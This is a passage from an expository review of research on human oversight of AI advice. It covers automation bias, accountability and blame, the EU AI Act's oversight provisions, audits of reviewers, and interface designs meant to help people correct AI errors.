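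Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources and got different scores. These differences may show only that people play differently when they think nobody is recording the game. The experiment also did not measure whether players caught errors.

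Accountability might also counter selective adherence, a form of overreliance in which people follow advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report an experiment in which 904 Dutch citizens were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants.

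They suggested that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination because of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Public criticism may have made the civil servants more careful, but they had all lived through the scandal, so there was no comparison group. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* proposed a better test, which was to tell randomly selected participants, before they decided, that they would be accountable for their decisions.

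Other researchers have put people under pressure by threatening to take away money. This differs from accountability because nobody has to explain a decision, but it shows what happens when errors have consequences. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowd-workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews. Some workers had fixed pay, while others started with a possible bonus and lost part of it for each wrong answer. They lost 80 cents out of $2 per error on half of the reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on the rest.

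The first version of the paper, subtitled "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making", analysed 85 workers. Those facing the larger loss switched to right advice more often than those on fixed pay (higher RAIR) and were no worse at resisting wrong advice (similar RSR). Those facing the smaller loss were worse at resisting wrong advice. But the differences were tiny, with effect sizes of about 0.02 out of a maximum of 1, and accuracy was 49% with the threat of a loss and 48% without.

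In a later version, with 302 participants, Haduong and Smith are more cautious, writing that they "did not find consistent benefits". The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but hardly changed their performance. Its effects on RAIR and RSR depended on whether and how the AI explained its advice. People were close to guessing on this task, so extra care could do little for them, because neither accountability nor a bonus can make up for missing knowledge.

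### Blame as a reason to agree or disagree

Blame can change how readily people override an AI even if they are no better at recognising its errors. An invented example shows how. Suppose a hospital blames a radiologist four times as severely for overriding a right recommendation as for following a wrong one. If she thinks that the probability of the tool being wrong is p, her expected blame is:

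- for following the tool: 1 × p
- for overriding it: 4 × (1 − p)

Overriding a recommendation is safer for her only if she thinks it is more than 80% likely to be wrong, so she will protect herself by following one that she thinks is 70% likely to be wrong. If the hospital reverses the two penalties, she will override any recommendation that she thinks is more than 20% likely to be wrong, including one that she thinks is 70% likely to be right.

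People can therefore protect themselves from blame either by following an AI's advice or by rejecting it. Following it is safer if the tool is standard practice and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. The EU's paper notes that people may not override a recommendation because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct. Rejecting the advice is safer if one type of error attracts far more blame than the other. For example, a doctor who expects a lawsuit over a missed bleed, but no complaint about an unnecessary scan, may order more scans whatever the tool recommends.

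Poland's employment service made it risky for advisers to override an algorithm. From 2014 to 2019, the algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

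Organisations can create the same imbalance unintentionally by asking for a written reason only when someone rejects the AI's advice. Rejecting the advice then means writing a paragraph that somebody may later criticise, while accepting it takes one click. They could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where people accept the advice.

### Responsibility without control

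Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they could barely control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over immediately in a confusing situation, with little training in flying manually at high altitude. They made mistakes, but blaming the crash only on "pilot error" leaves out the sensors, the training and the sudden handover.

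A fatal crash in Arizona is a less clear example of the idea. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching television on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. She had some control, because she could have watched the road. But US investigators found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive.

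Decision aids may make users feel less responsible, even if others still blame them. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that accountability could decline if computers weaken a user's sense of moral agency.

Recent evidence suggests that working with an AI may have the opposite effect when something goes wrong and nobody knows why. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants considered a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or another person, and whose team made a harmful mistake. Some imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else. The table shows how responsible they held the employee on a 100-point scale.

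| Participants | Mistake | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging themselves | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Judging someone else | More harmful | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Judging someone else | Less harmful | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Judging themselves | Irresponsible lending | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Judging someone else | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Judging themselves | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |

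In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI. This is surprising because people usually avoid blaming themselves and many distrust AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing the AI as less autonomous than a person. If the AI only does what its designers and the bank set it up to do, the employee seems to be the one who could have acted differently.

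Following an AI may therefore protect people from blame less than they expect. If observers assume that the human had a real choice, they may also blame employees who had none. However, participants read about an imaginary mistake at a bank and were not affected by its consequences. The researchers did not preregister the studies. They compared an AI teammate with a human one, so the results do not show how people would divide blame between an employee and the company that built the AI. The results also do not show that people who feel more responsible catch more errors.

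Blaming the nearest person can be easier for an organisation than finding the cause. According to the EU's paper, an organisation whose controller misses a critical alert should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. If it only disciplines the controller, the next controller will face the same number of alerts.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duty to provide human oversight between two organisations. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices.

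Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider has to enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

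Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. These duties fall on organisations, not on the individual overseer, and breaking them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small firms).

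These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A hospital's bleed detector would normally come under the later date.

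Data protection law generally prohibits letting a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect people. A decision still counts as made by a machine alone if a person merely signs the result. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The AI Act covers much of what a checker needs, but some of its requirements may be less effective than they appear. In a test described in Skitka's NASA report, students who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. That is a useful reduction, but the students taught about the bias still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce the number of unreported events they missed. Telling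 students that they must verify every instruction had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the screen.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In Skitka's experiment, pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. But each pair shared a screen, only one of them could respond to events, and the other also had arithmetic to do. Requiring separate checks may therefore be important, because two people who don't know each other's answers cannot rely on each other in the same way.

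Neither article specifies what share of errors overseers have to catch. An organisation could appoint qualified people, train them and give them authority, and still not know whether they correct anything.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide. Green argues that the policies also help governments adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can reassure the public that a person makes the final decision. When the algorithm causes harm, agencies and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

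Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The EU's 2025 paper supports much of this criticism. It identifies a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that reviewers have real authority, know what to do and can make up for a bad system. In 2020, for example, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The paper concludes that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected outright rather than left for human reviewers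 to correct.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight the way democracies design government, on the assumption that people in power will make mistakes or serve their own interests. Organisations would have to justify their use of a system and publish tests of how well their overseers perform. Overseers would serve limited terms, share decisions with others and have narrowly defined powers, and people affected by a decision could challenge it in court. Laux concedes that these measures would not make AI free of risk.

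An experiment by the European Commission's research centre, described in the EU's paper, shows one difficulty with this proposal. About 1,400 professionals made recruitment or lending decisions, some advised by an AI designed to be fair and others by one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. If everyone in an organisation shares its priorities, rotating the reviewers or adding another will not change much.

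Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer another reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person can make a system worse, for instance by combining human slowness with a machine's inflexibility, but they argue that correcting errors is only one reason to involve people. A person can also treat someone with dignity, explain a decision or slow the process down. They think lawmakers should specify the person's role and provide the support it requires. This answers Green only in part, because a welfare applicant who gets a courteous explanation of a wrong decision still loses the money.

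Green and Laux both want organisations to justify an AI system and test the people who oversee it, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to assess, since it depends on what governments would have done without those rules. If governments would have used the same algorithms with no reviewer, even weak oversight might be an improvement. In addition to oversight, the AI Act sets requirements for accuracy and data quality, and it already bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Green's objection is strongest where an organisation uses a human reviewer as an excuse not to fix a system it knows is unreliable.

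### Auditing the reviewers

The simplest way to audit reviewers is to count how often they override the AI. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. According to the EU's paper, this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising their own judgement.

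An auditor can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer is checking well. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer overrides five, a rate of 5%. All 100 final decisions are right if she overrides the tool's five errors, but only 90 are right if she overrides five correct answers instead.

An override rate is more informative if the auditor also knows how often the AI is wrong. The share of errors that reviewers correct can be no higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate. If a tool is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers override it in 5%, they correct at most a quarter of its errors, even if every override is justified. For a tool like VioGén, the error rate is hard to establish. If the police protect a woman because the system rates her risk as high, and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have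 worked.

Override rates also make bad targets. If managers expect reviewers to override 10% of recommendations from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewers will have to override at least five correct recommendations in every 100.

Review times have a similar weakness. A very short time can prove that nobody checked properly, as when a radiologist signs off after eight seconds on a scan that takes 40 seconds just to scroll through. But a long time is little evidence of careful checking. Haduong and Smith's participants took longer when they could lose money, without doing noticeably better, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave the file open while she does something else. Comparing times across cases is more useful. A reviewer who spends the same eight seconds on routine and high-risk cases is probably not adjusting her effort to the risk.

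To find out whether reviewers catch errors, an auditor has to establish the right answer in a random sample of cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the AI. Checking only the overrides would show whether they were justified, but not which errors the reviewer missed. In some of the sampled cases, reviewers could record their own answer before seeing the AI's, a method the EU's paper suggests for detecting automation bias. The auditor could then calculate RAIR and RSR.

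If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 400 cases will contain only about 20 errors. If reviewers caught ten of them, the true share of errors they catch could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. That might be enough to show a department has a problem, but it would be unfair to judge one radiologist on her share of those 20 errors. The EU's paper adds that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, so it comes too late for the people in the sample and misses errors in everyone else's cases.

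Audits also have to be repeated, because reviewers' checking may change as they get used to a system. In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher reports that AI systems designed for quick, direct answers were associated with growing reliance, which later made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. A hospital that audits its radiologists only in the first month could miss this decline.

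An audit can improve checking as well as measure it if reviewers know about it in advance. Suppose a hospital announces that a senior radiologist will discuss a random sample of next month's reports with the radiologists who signed them. If the sample includes agreements with the tool as well as overrides, and nobody knows what the senior radiologist thinks of the tool, the audit comes close to meeting Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. It would be much less useful if the hospital used the discussions mainly to decide whom to punish, because radiologists would have a reason to choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

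## Which ways of presenting AI advice help people correct it?

A hospital can also change how and when its radiologists see an AI tool's answer. The software could hide the answer until they have recorded their own, show it only on request, withhold it when it is likely to be wrong, put a warning beside it, or add other AI systems' answers. These changes usually cost less than training or bonuses, and they reach everyone who uses the software.

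A new screen design may help people tell wrong advice from right, or it may just make them more reluctant to follow any advice. Adding RAIR and RSR together is a quick way to check which has happened. If people switch to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, the total is 100%. A total well above 100% means people can tell right advice from wrong to some extent. In the invented example of screen designs A and B, the total was 120% for both, although the radiologists overrode the tool far more readily with A.

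### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick decisions so that people think them through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one. With AI advice, some versions make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and others show the advice or its explanation only when people ask for it.

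*To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested forcing designs on choices about nutrition. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with explanations that appeared straight away, but participants liked the most effective ones least. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs worked especially poorly for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help. *AI Watchdog* also reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete ones did. It may therefore be better to show people the complete answer when they can easily check it.

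### Advice on request

Buçinca and colleagues reported the results of their forcing designs together, so it was unclear whether showing AI output only on request works on its own. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this separately in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Online participants in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI system was right on 92.5% of the pairs, and participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often.

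In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and could press a key to see it on the others. They pressed the key on 27% of those pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same in both conditions. When they had to ask for the verdict, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right (p = .049) and slightly better on pairs it got wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance.

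People were more likely to follow a verdict they had asked for than one that appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people asked when they were unsure. If so, people who request advice get it when they are least able to reject it.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but sometimes had to ask for the similarity score behind it. The verdict was "match" if the score was above 60%. They asked for the score on 20% of the pairs the AI got wrong and 12% of those it got right, so they were somewhat more suspicious when the AI was wrong. After asking, they followed the verdict less often, which made them less accurate when the AI was right and did not significantly help when it was wrong. The score could not resolve their doubts because the verdict was based on that same score.

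### Advice only after a disagreement

In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs without help, some with the AI's verdict on screen from the start, and some by giving their own answer first. For these last pairs, they saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table shows how many mistakes they made per 1,000 pairs, of which the AI got 75 wrong.

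| Type of mistake | Verdict always shown | Verdict shown after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 21 | 9 |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Both arrangements were better than no advice, and they did not differ significantly in total mistakes. People who saw the verdict only after a disagreement were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI, but the margin is too small to establish complementary performance.

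In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, seeing the AI's verdict only after a disagreement improved people's final decisions when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong, with 28 mistakes on the 75 pairs instead of 21. This is the opposite of the pattern they conclude from their three experiments, that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more good advice.

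The researchers attribute those extra mistakes to pairs on which the person and the AI made the same error, so no verdict appeared. This is probably not the main reason, since people had made these errors before the AI was involved. Their first answers were right on 74% of the pairs the AI got wrong. They then abandoned about one in six of those right answers when they learned that the AI disagreed, and finished at 62%. When the verdict was on screen from the start, they finished at 72%, close to their unaided accuracy.

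When a verdict appears only after a disagreement, its appearance alone may lead people to think they have made a mistake. In this experiment, they had made one in 64% of these cases. The comparison is based on little data, because each person saw only three pairs in each condition that the AI got wrong.

RAIR in this arrangement was 59% and RSR was 84%, a total of 143%, so people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. It is unclear whether the arrangement caused this, because nobody recorded people's first answers when the verdict was always on screen. People were also no more confident when they rightly accepted a verdict than when they made a mistake. They had to judge every pair themselves first, which removes most of the time an AI might save.

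### Withholding doubtful predictions

With selective prediction, an AI system withholds predictions that might mislead people and leaves those decisions to them. Developers have often evaluated this on past data, assuming that people who get no prediction decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians.

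The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, looked for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease (the same three causes as in Jabbour's 2023 experiment with heat maps), and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, and an AI model scored each cause out of 100. Every clinician saw three cases without AI, then six with it. A randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the researchers hid the scores that were mostly wrong and showed "the model defers to you" instead.

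The table shows percentages. The first five rows cover the predictions that the researchers hid from the second group, and the last two cover the rest.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Doubtful scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63 | 53 | 62 |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Conditions missed | 39 | 44 | 46 |
| Needed treatments not given | 31 | 41 | 42 |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40 | 55 | 41 |
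| AI mostly right: correct diagnoses | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| AI mostly right: correct treatment decisions | 76 | 81 | 83 |

Hiding the doubtful scores restored almost all of the lost diagnostic accuracy and kept the benefit of the good predictions. But clinicians more often failed to give needed treatments than they had without AI, a statistically significant rise from 31% to 42%. They also missed more of the conditions, though that rise was not statistically significant.

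Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure but defers on pneumonia. The clinician may treat the heart failure and give too little thought to the pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the displayed conditions come to mind more easily, or that clinicians take a missing score to mean the patient does not have the condition. They had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by requiring everyone in the group to confirm that deferral did not express an opinion.

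Familiarity with such tools may help. The share of needed treatments not given rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work, compared with 2 points among those who had. But the experienced group was older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare the two groups. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise.

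The researchers also used the confirmed diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which no hospital could do when making a diagnosis. The hidden predictions were right only about 10% of the time, and a system that could identify them so well would be more accurate if it reversed them instead. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it will hide some good predictions and show some wrong ones made with high confidence. If it decided its high-confidence cases alone, people would have no chance to catch those errors. The study therefore shows how people react when an AI defers, but real systems will probably protect them less from wrong predictions.

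### A warning light beside the answer

A less drastic option is to show every recommendation but warn people about the doubtful ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, reports a randomised trial of this idea. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. In the same group's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points.

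One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

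The trial tested both cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can affect how much people trust the AI in general but not which answers they doubt. The traffic light can affect both. The published summary does not report results separately for cases with right and wrong recommendations. If all of the benefit came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 points on each of those. If misplaced warnings also lowered physicians' scores on the other three, the benefit on the planted errors was larger.

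The light will sometimes be wrong too. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations if half are wrong, as in the trial, and if 5% are wrong, as with a good tool.

| Wrong recommendations | Red lights | Red lights that are justified | Errors with a green light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 400 (89%) | 100 |
| 50 | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 |

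The same light is far less convincing when errors are rare. Seven in ten warnings are then false alarms, and physicians may learn to ignore them. Physicians who trust the light completely will never check the ten errors it marks green. A green light could even make those errors harder to catch than having no light, because it looks like independent confirmation.

Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other language models to spot. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes on its own, so models with similar training were not especially likely to make them too. When ChatGPT does make a mistake on its own, the other models may make the same one and turn the light green. A better trial would use natural errors, give some physicians only one of the two cues, and include some deliberately wrong lights.

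### Should the AI go first or second?

A radiologist may anchor on the AI's answer if she sees it first, or cling to her own if she answers before seeing it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a collaborator.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read the AI's analysis of a written case before they answered. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers and decided whether to revise those answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its diagnoses with the physician's, comment on each one and discuss the case.

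Physicians scored 75% on average with reference sources alone, 82% when the AI gave its opinion second, and 85% when it gave its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference smaller than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

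Both orders can improve diagnoses, but these results are little help in judging whether physicians catch the AI's errors, because Everett and colleagues did not report scores separately for cases where the AI was wrong. With an AI this accurate, physicians could do better simply by adopting more of its answers. If that is why having the AI go first helped, the same order could do more harm in cases the AI gets wrong. After the AI gave a second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

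The transcripts include one successful correction. The AI described a patient as having a fever, a physician pointed out that the case did not say so, and the AI accepted the correction. The patient felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The claim was easy to check because the temperature was in the case description.

The AI could also anchor on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases where it gave a second opinion after seeing them, but in only 3% of cases where it went first, even though the researchers had told it to ignore the physician's answers. Because such agreement partly repeats the physician's own opinion, it is weaker confirmation than agreement reached independently. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's answer before the AI sees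 the physician's, then hiding it until the physician has answered.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI tool that listens to a consultation and updates its suggested diagnoses as the patient talks. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it.

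When the tool's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The first figure alone would overstate overreliance, because seeing the suggestion accounts for at most about 17 points of it, and even that difference was not statistically significant (p = .09). With live advice, doctors give no first answer to compare with their final one, so researchers need a group without AI to avoid blaming the tool for mistakes doctors would have made anyway.

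### Asking several AI systems

People who doubt one AI system can ask others. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 260 participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to see the other person again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and gave a final answer. Each system was right on exactly 70% of cases, but the systems erred on different ones.

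People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on the income task (73.7% versus 70.6%) and on the dating task, but not on the reoffending task. Having five advisers didn't improve accuracy further. People with three advisers may have improved just by following the majority, without becoming better at judging advice. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 78% of the time. Advisers trained on the same data will share some errors, which makes their majority less accurate than that.

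The next table shows how people with three advisers responded when they disagreed with the majority. The totals are approximate because the figures are averages across participants.

| Task | Advisers | RAIR (%) | RSR (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90 | 21 | 111 |
| Income | Split | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54 | 42 | 96 |
| Reoffending | Split | 31 | 75 | 106 |
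| Dating | Unanimous | 59 | 32 | 91 |
| Dating | Split | 37 | 65 | 102 |

When one adviser dissented, people resisted a wrong majority much more often but also accepted a right one much less often. These two rates added up to about 100% with or without a dissenter, so people could hardly tell a right majority from a wrong one. The dissent mainly made them more likely to keep their first answer.

Dissent can still be useful, because the majority is more likely to be wrong when advisers disagree. But with five advisers on the reoffending task, a single dissenter cut the share of correct majorities that participants accepted from 68% to 35%, without making people significantly more likely to reject wrong ones. When the advisers split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy on any task, and participants' confidence tended to fall.

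Some participants wrote that repeated agreement among the advisers felt like pressure, and others wrote that they had treated it as a vote. When Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a chatty style in a test with another 88 people, neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. They also warn that anyone can create an artificial majority by running many copies of an AI. A hospital could do this unintentionally by consulting three products built on the same model, which may all repeat the same opinion.

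### Resisting bad advice and using good advice

The table compares the remedies. The comparison is with a single AI's advice shown from the start, except where the table specifies something else.

| Remedy | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Main cost or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Slightly worse | No clear difference | People readily follow what they ask for |
| Advice after disagreement | Better | Worse | A full first judgement on every case |
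| Doubtful predictions hidden | About the same | Better diagnoses | More missed treatments than without AI |
| Benchmark figure and traffic light | Not reported separately (7.6 points better overall) | Not reported separately | Wrong lights, especially if errors are rare |
| AI first instead of second | Not reported separately (no clear overall difference) | Not reported separately | Each side can anchor on the other |
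| One dissenter among three AIs, compared with unanimity | People accept it less | People resist it more | Little sign that people can tell which is which |

A screen that only makes people more reluctant to follow advice becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. In the invented example of 100 head scans, the tool could correct the radiologists on 20 scans and mislead them on ten. A new design that raised RSR by 20 percentage points and lowered RAIR by 20 would save two right answers and lose four. If a better tool could still correct them on 20 scans but mislead them on only two, the design would save 0.4 right answers and still lose four. It would then be worth using only if accepting a wrong answer did at least ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

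To avoid this trade-off, a remedy has to give people information that helps them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A traffic-light rating can do this if the models behind it make different mistakes from the AI they rate. Asking people to make their own judgement first can also help if they have information the AI lacks. Making a radiologist wait, click or write a sentence before she sees the AI's answer adds no such information unless she uses the time to look at the scan again.

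## Does a human checker still help when the AI is usually better?

A person who reviews an AI system's answers raises accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI tool reads 1,000 head scans for bleeds and gets 950 right. Suppose a radiologist then reviews them all and corrects 60% of the tool's 50 errors, or 30 scans, but also changes 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, or 38 scans. The final reports are right on 942 scans, eight fewer than if nobody had reviewed them.

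Even if the radiologist wrongly changes only 2% of the tool's right answers, her review helps only when the tool makes enough errors. The table shows how her review would affect 1,000 answers from tools of different accuracy.

| Tool's accuracy | Errors corrected (60%) | Right answers spoiled (2%) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 18 | +42 |
| 95% | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| 99% | 6 | 20 | −14 |

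Once the tool is right more than about 97% of the time, her review lowers accuracy, although she is no worse at her job.

A reviewer could adapt to a better tool by overriding it less often. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who has any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and who sets her threshold perfectly, never lowers accuracy, but she may add almost nothing. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. At that level, with a 95% accurate tool, the best policy is to override about one scan in 1,600, which adds one right answer in every 11,000 scans. With a d′ of 2, the best policy adds nine or ten right answers in every 1,000 scans. A hospital with a very accurate tool therefore gains little from a reviewer unless she is very good at recognising its errors.

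### What the experiments show on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

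People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The table breaks down the second comparison.

| Type of result | Together, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |
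| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. People usually move only part of the way towards advice, so if the AI is better than they are, their final accuracy falls between their own and the AI's. If they are better than the AI, they need to accept only a few good corrections from it to do better than either would alone.

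Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same screen for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, so they would have done better to let the AI decide. They scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on pictures of birds.

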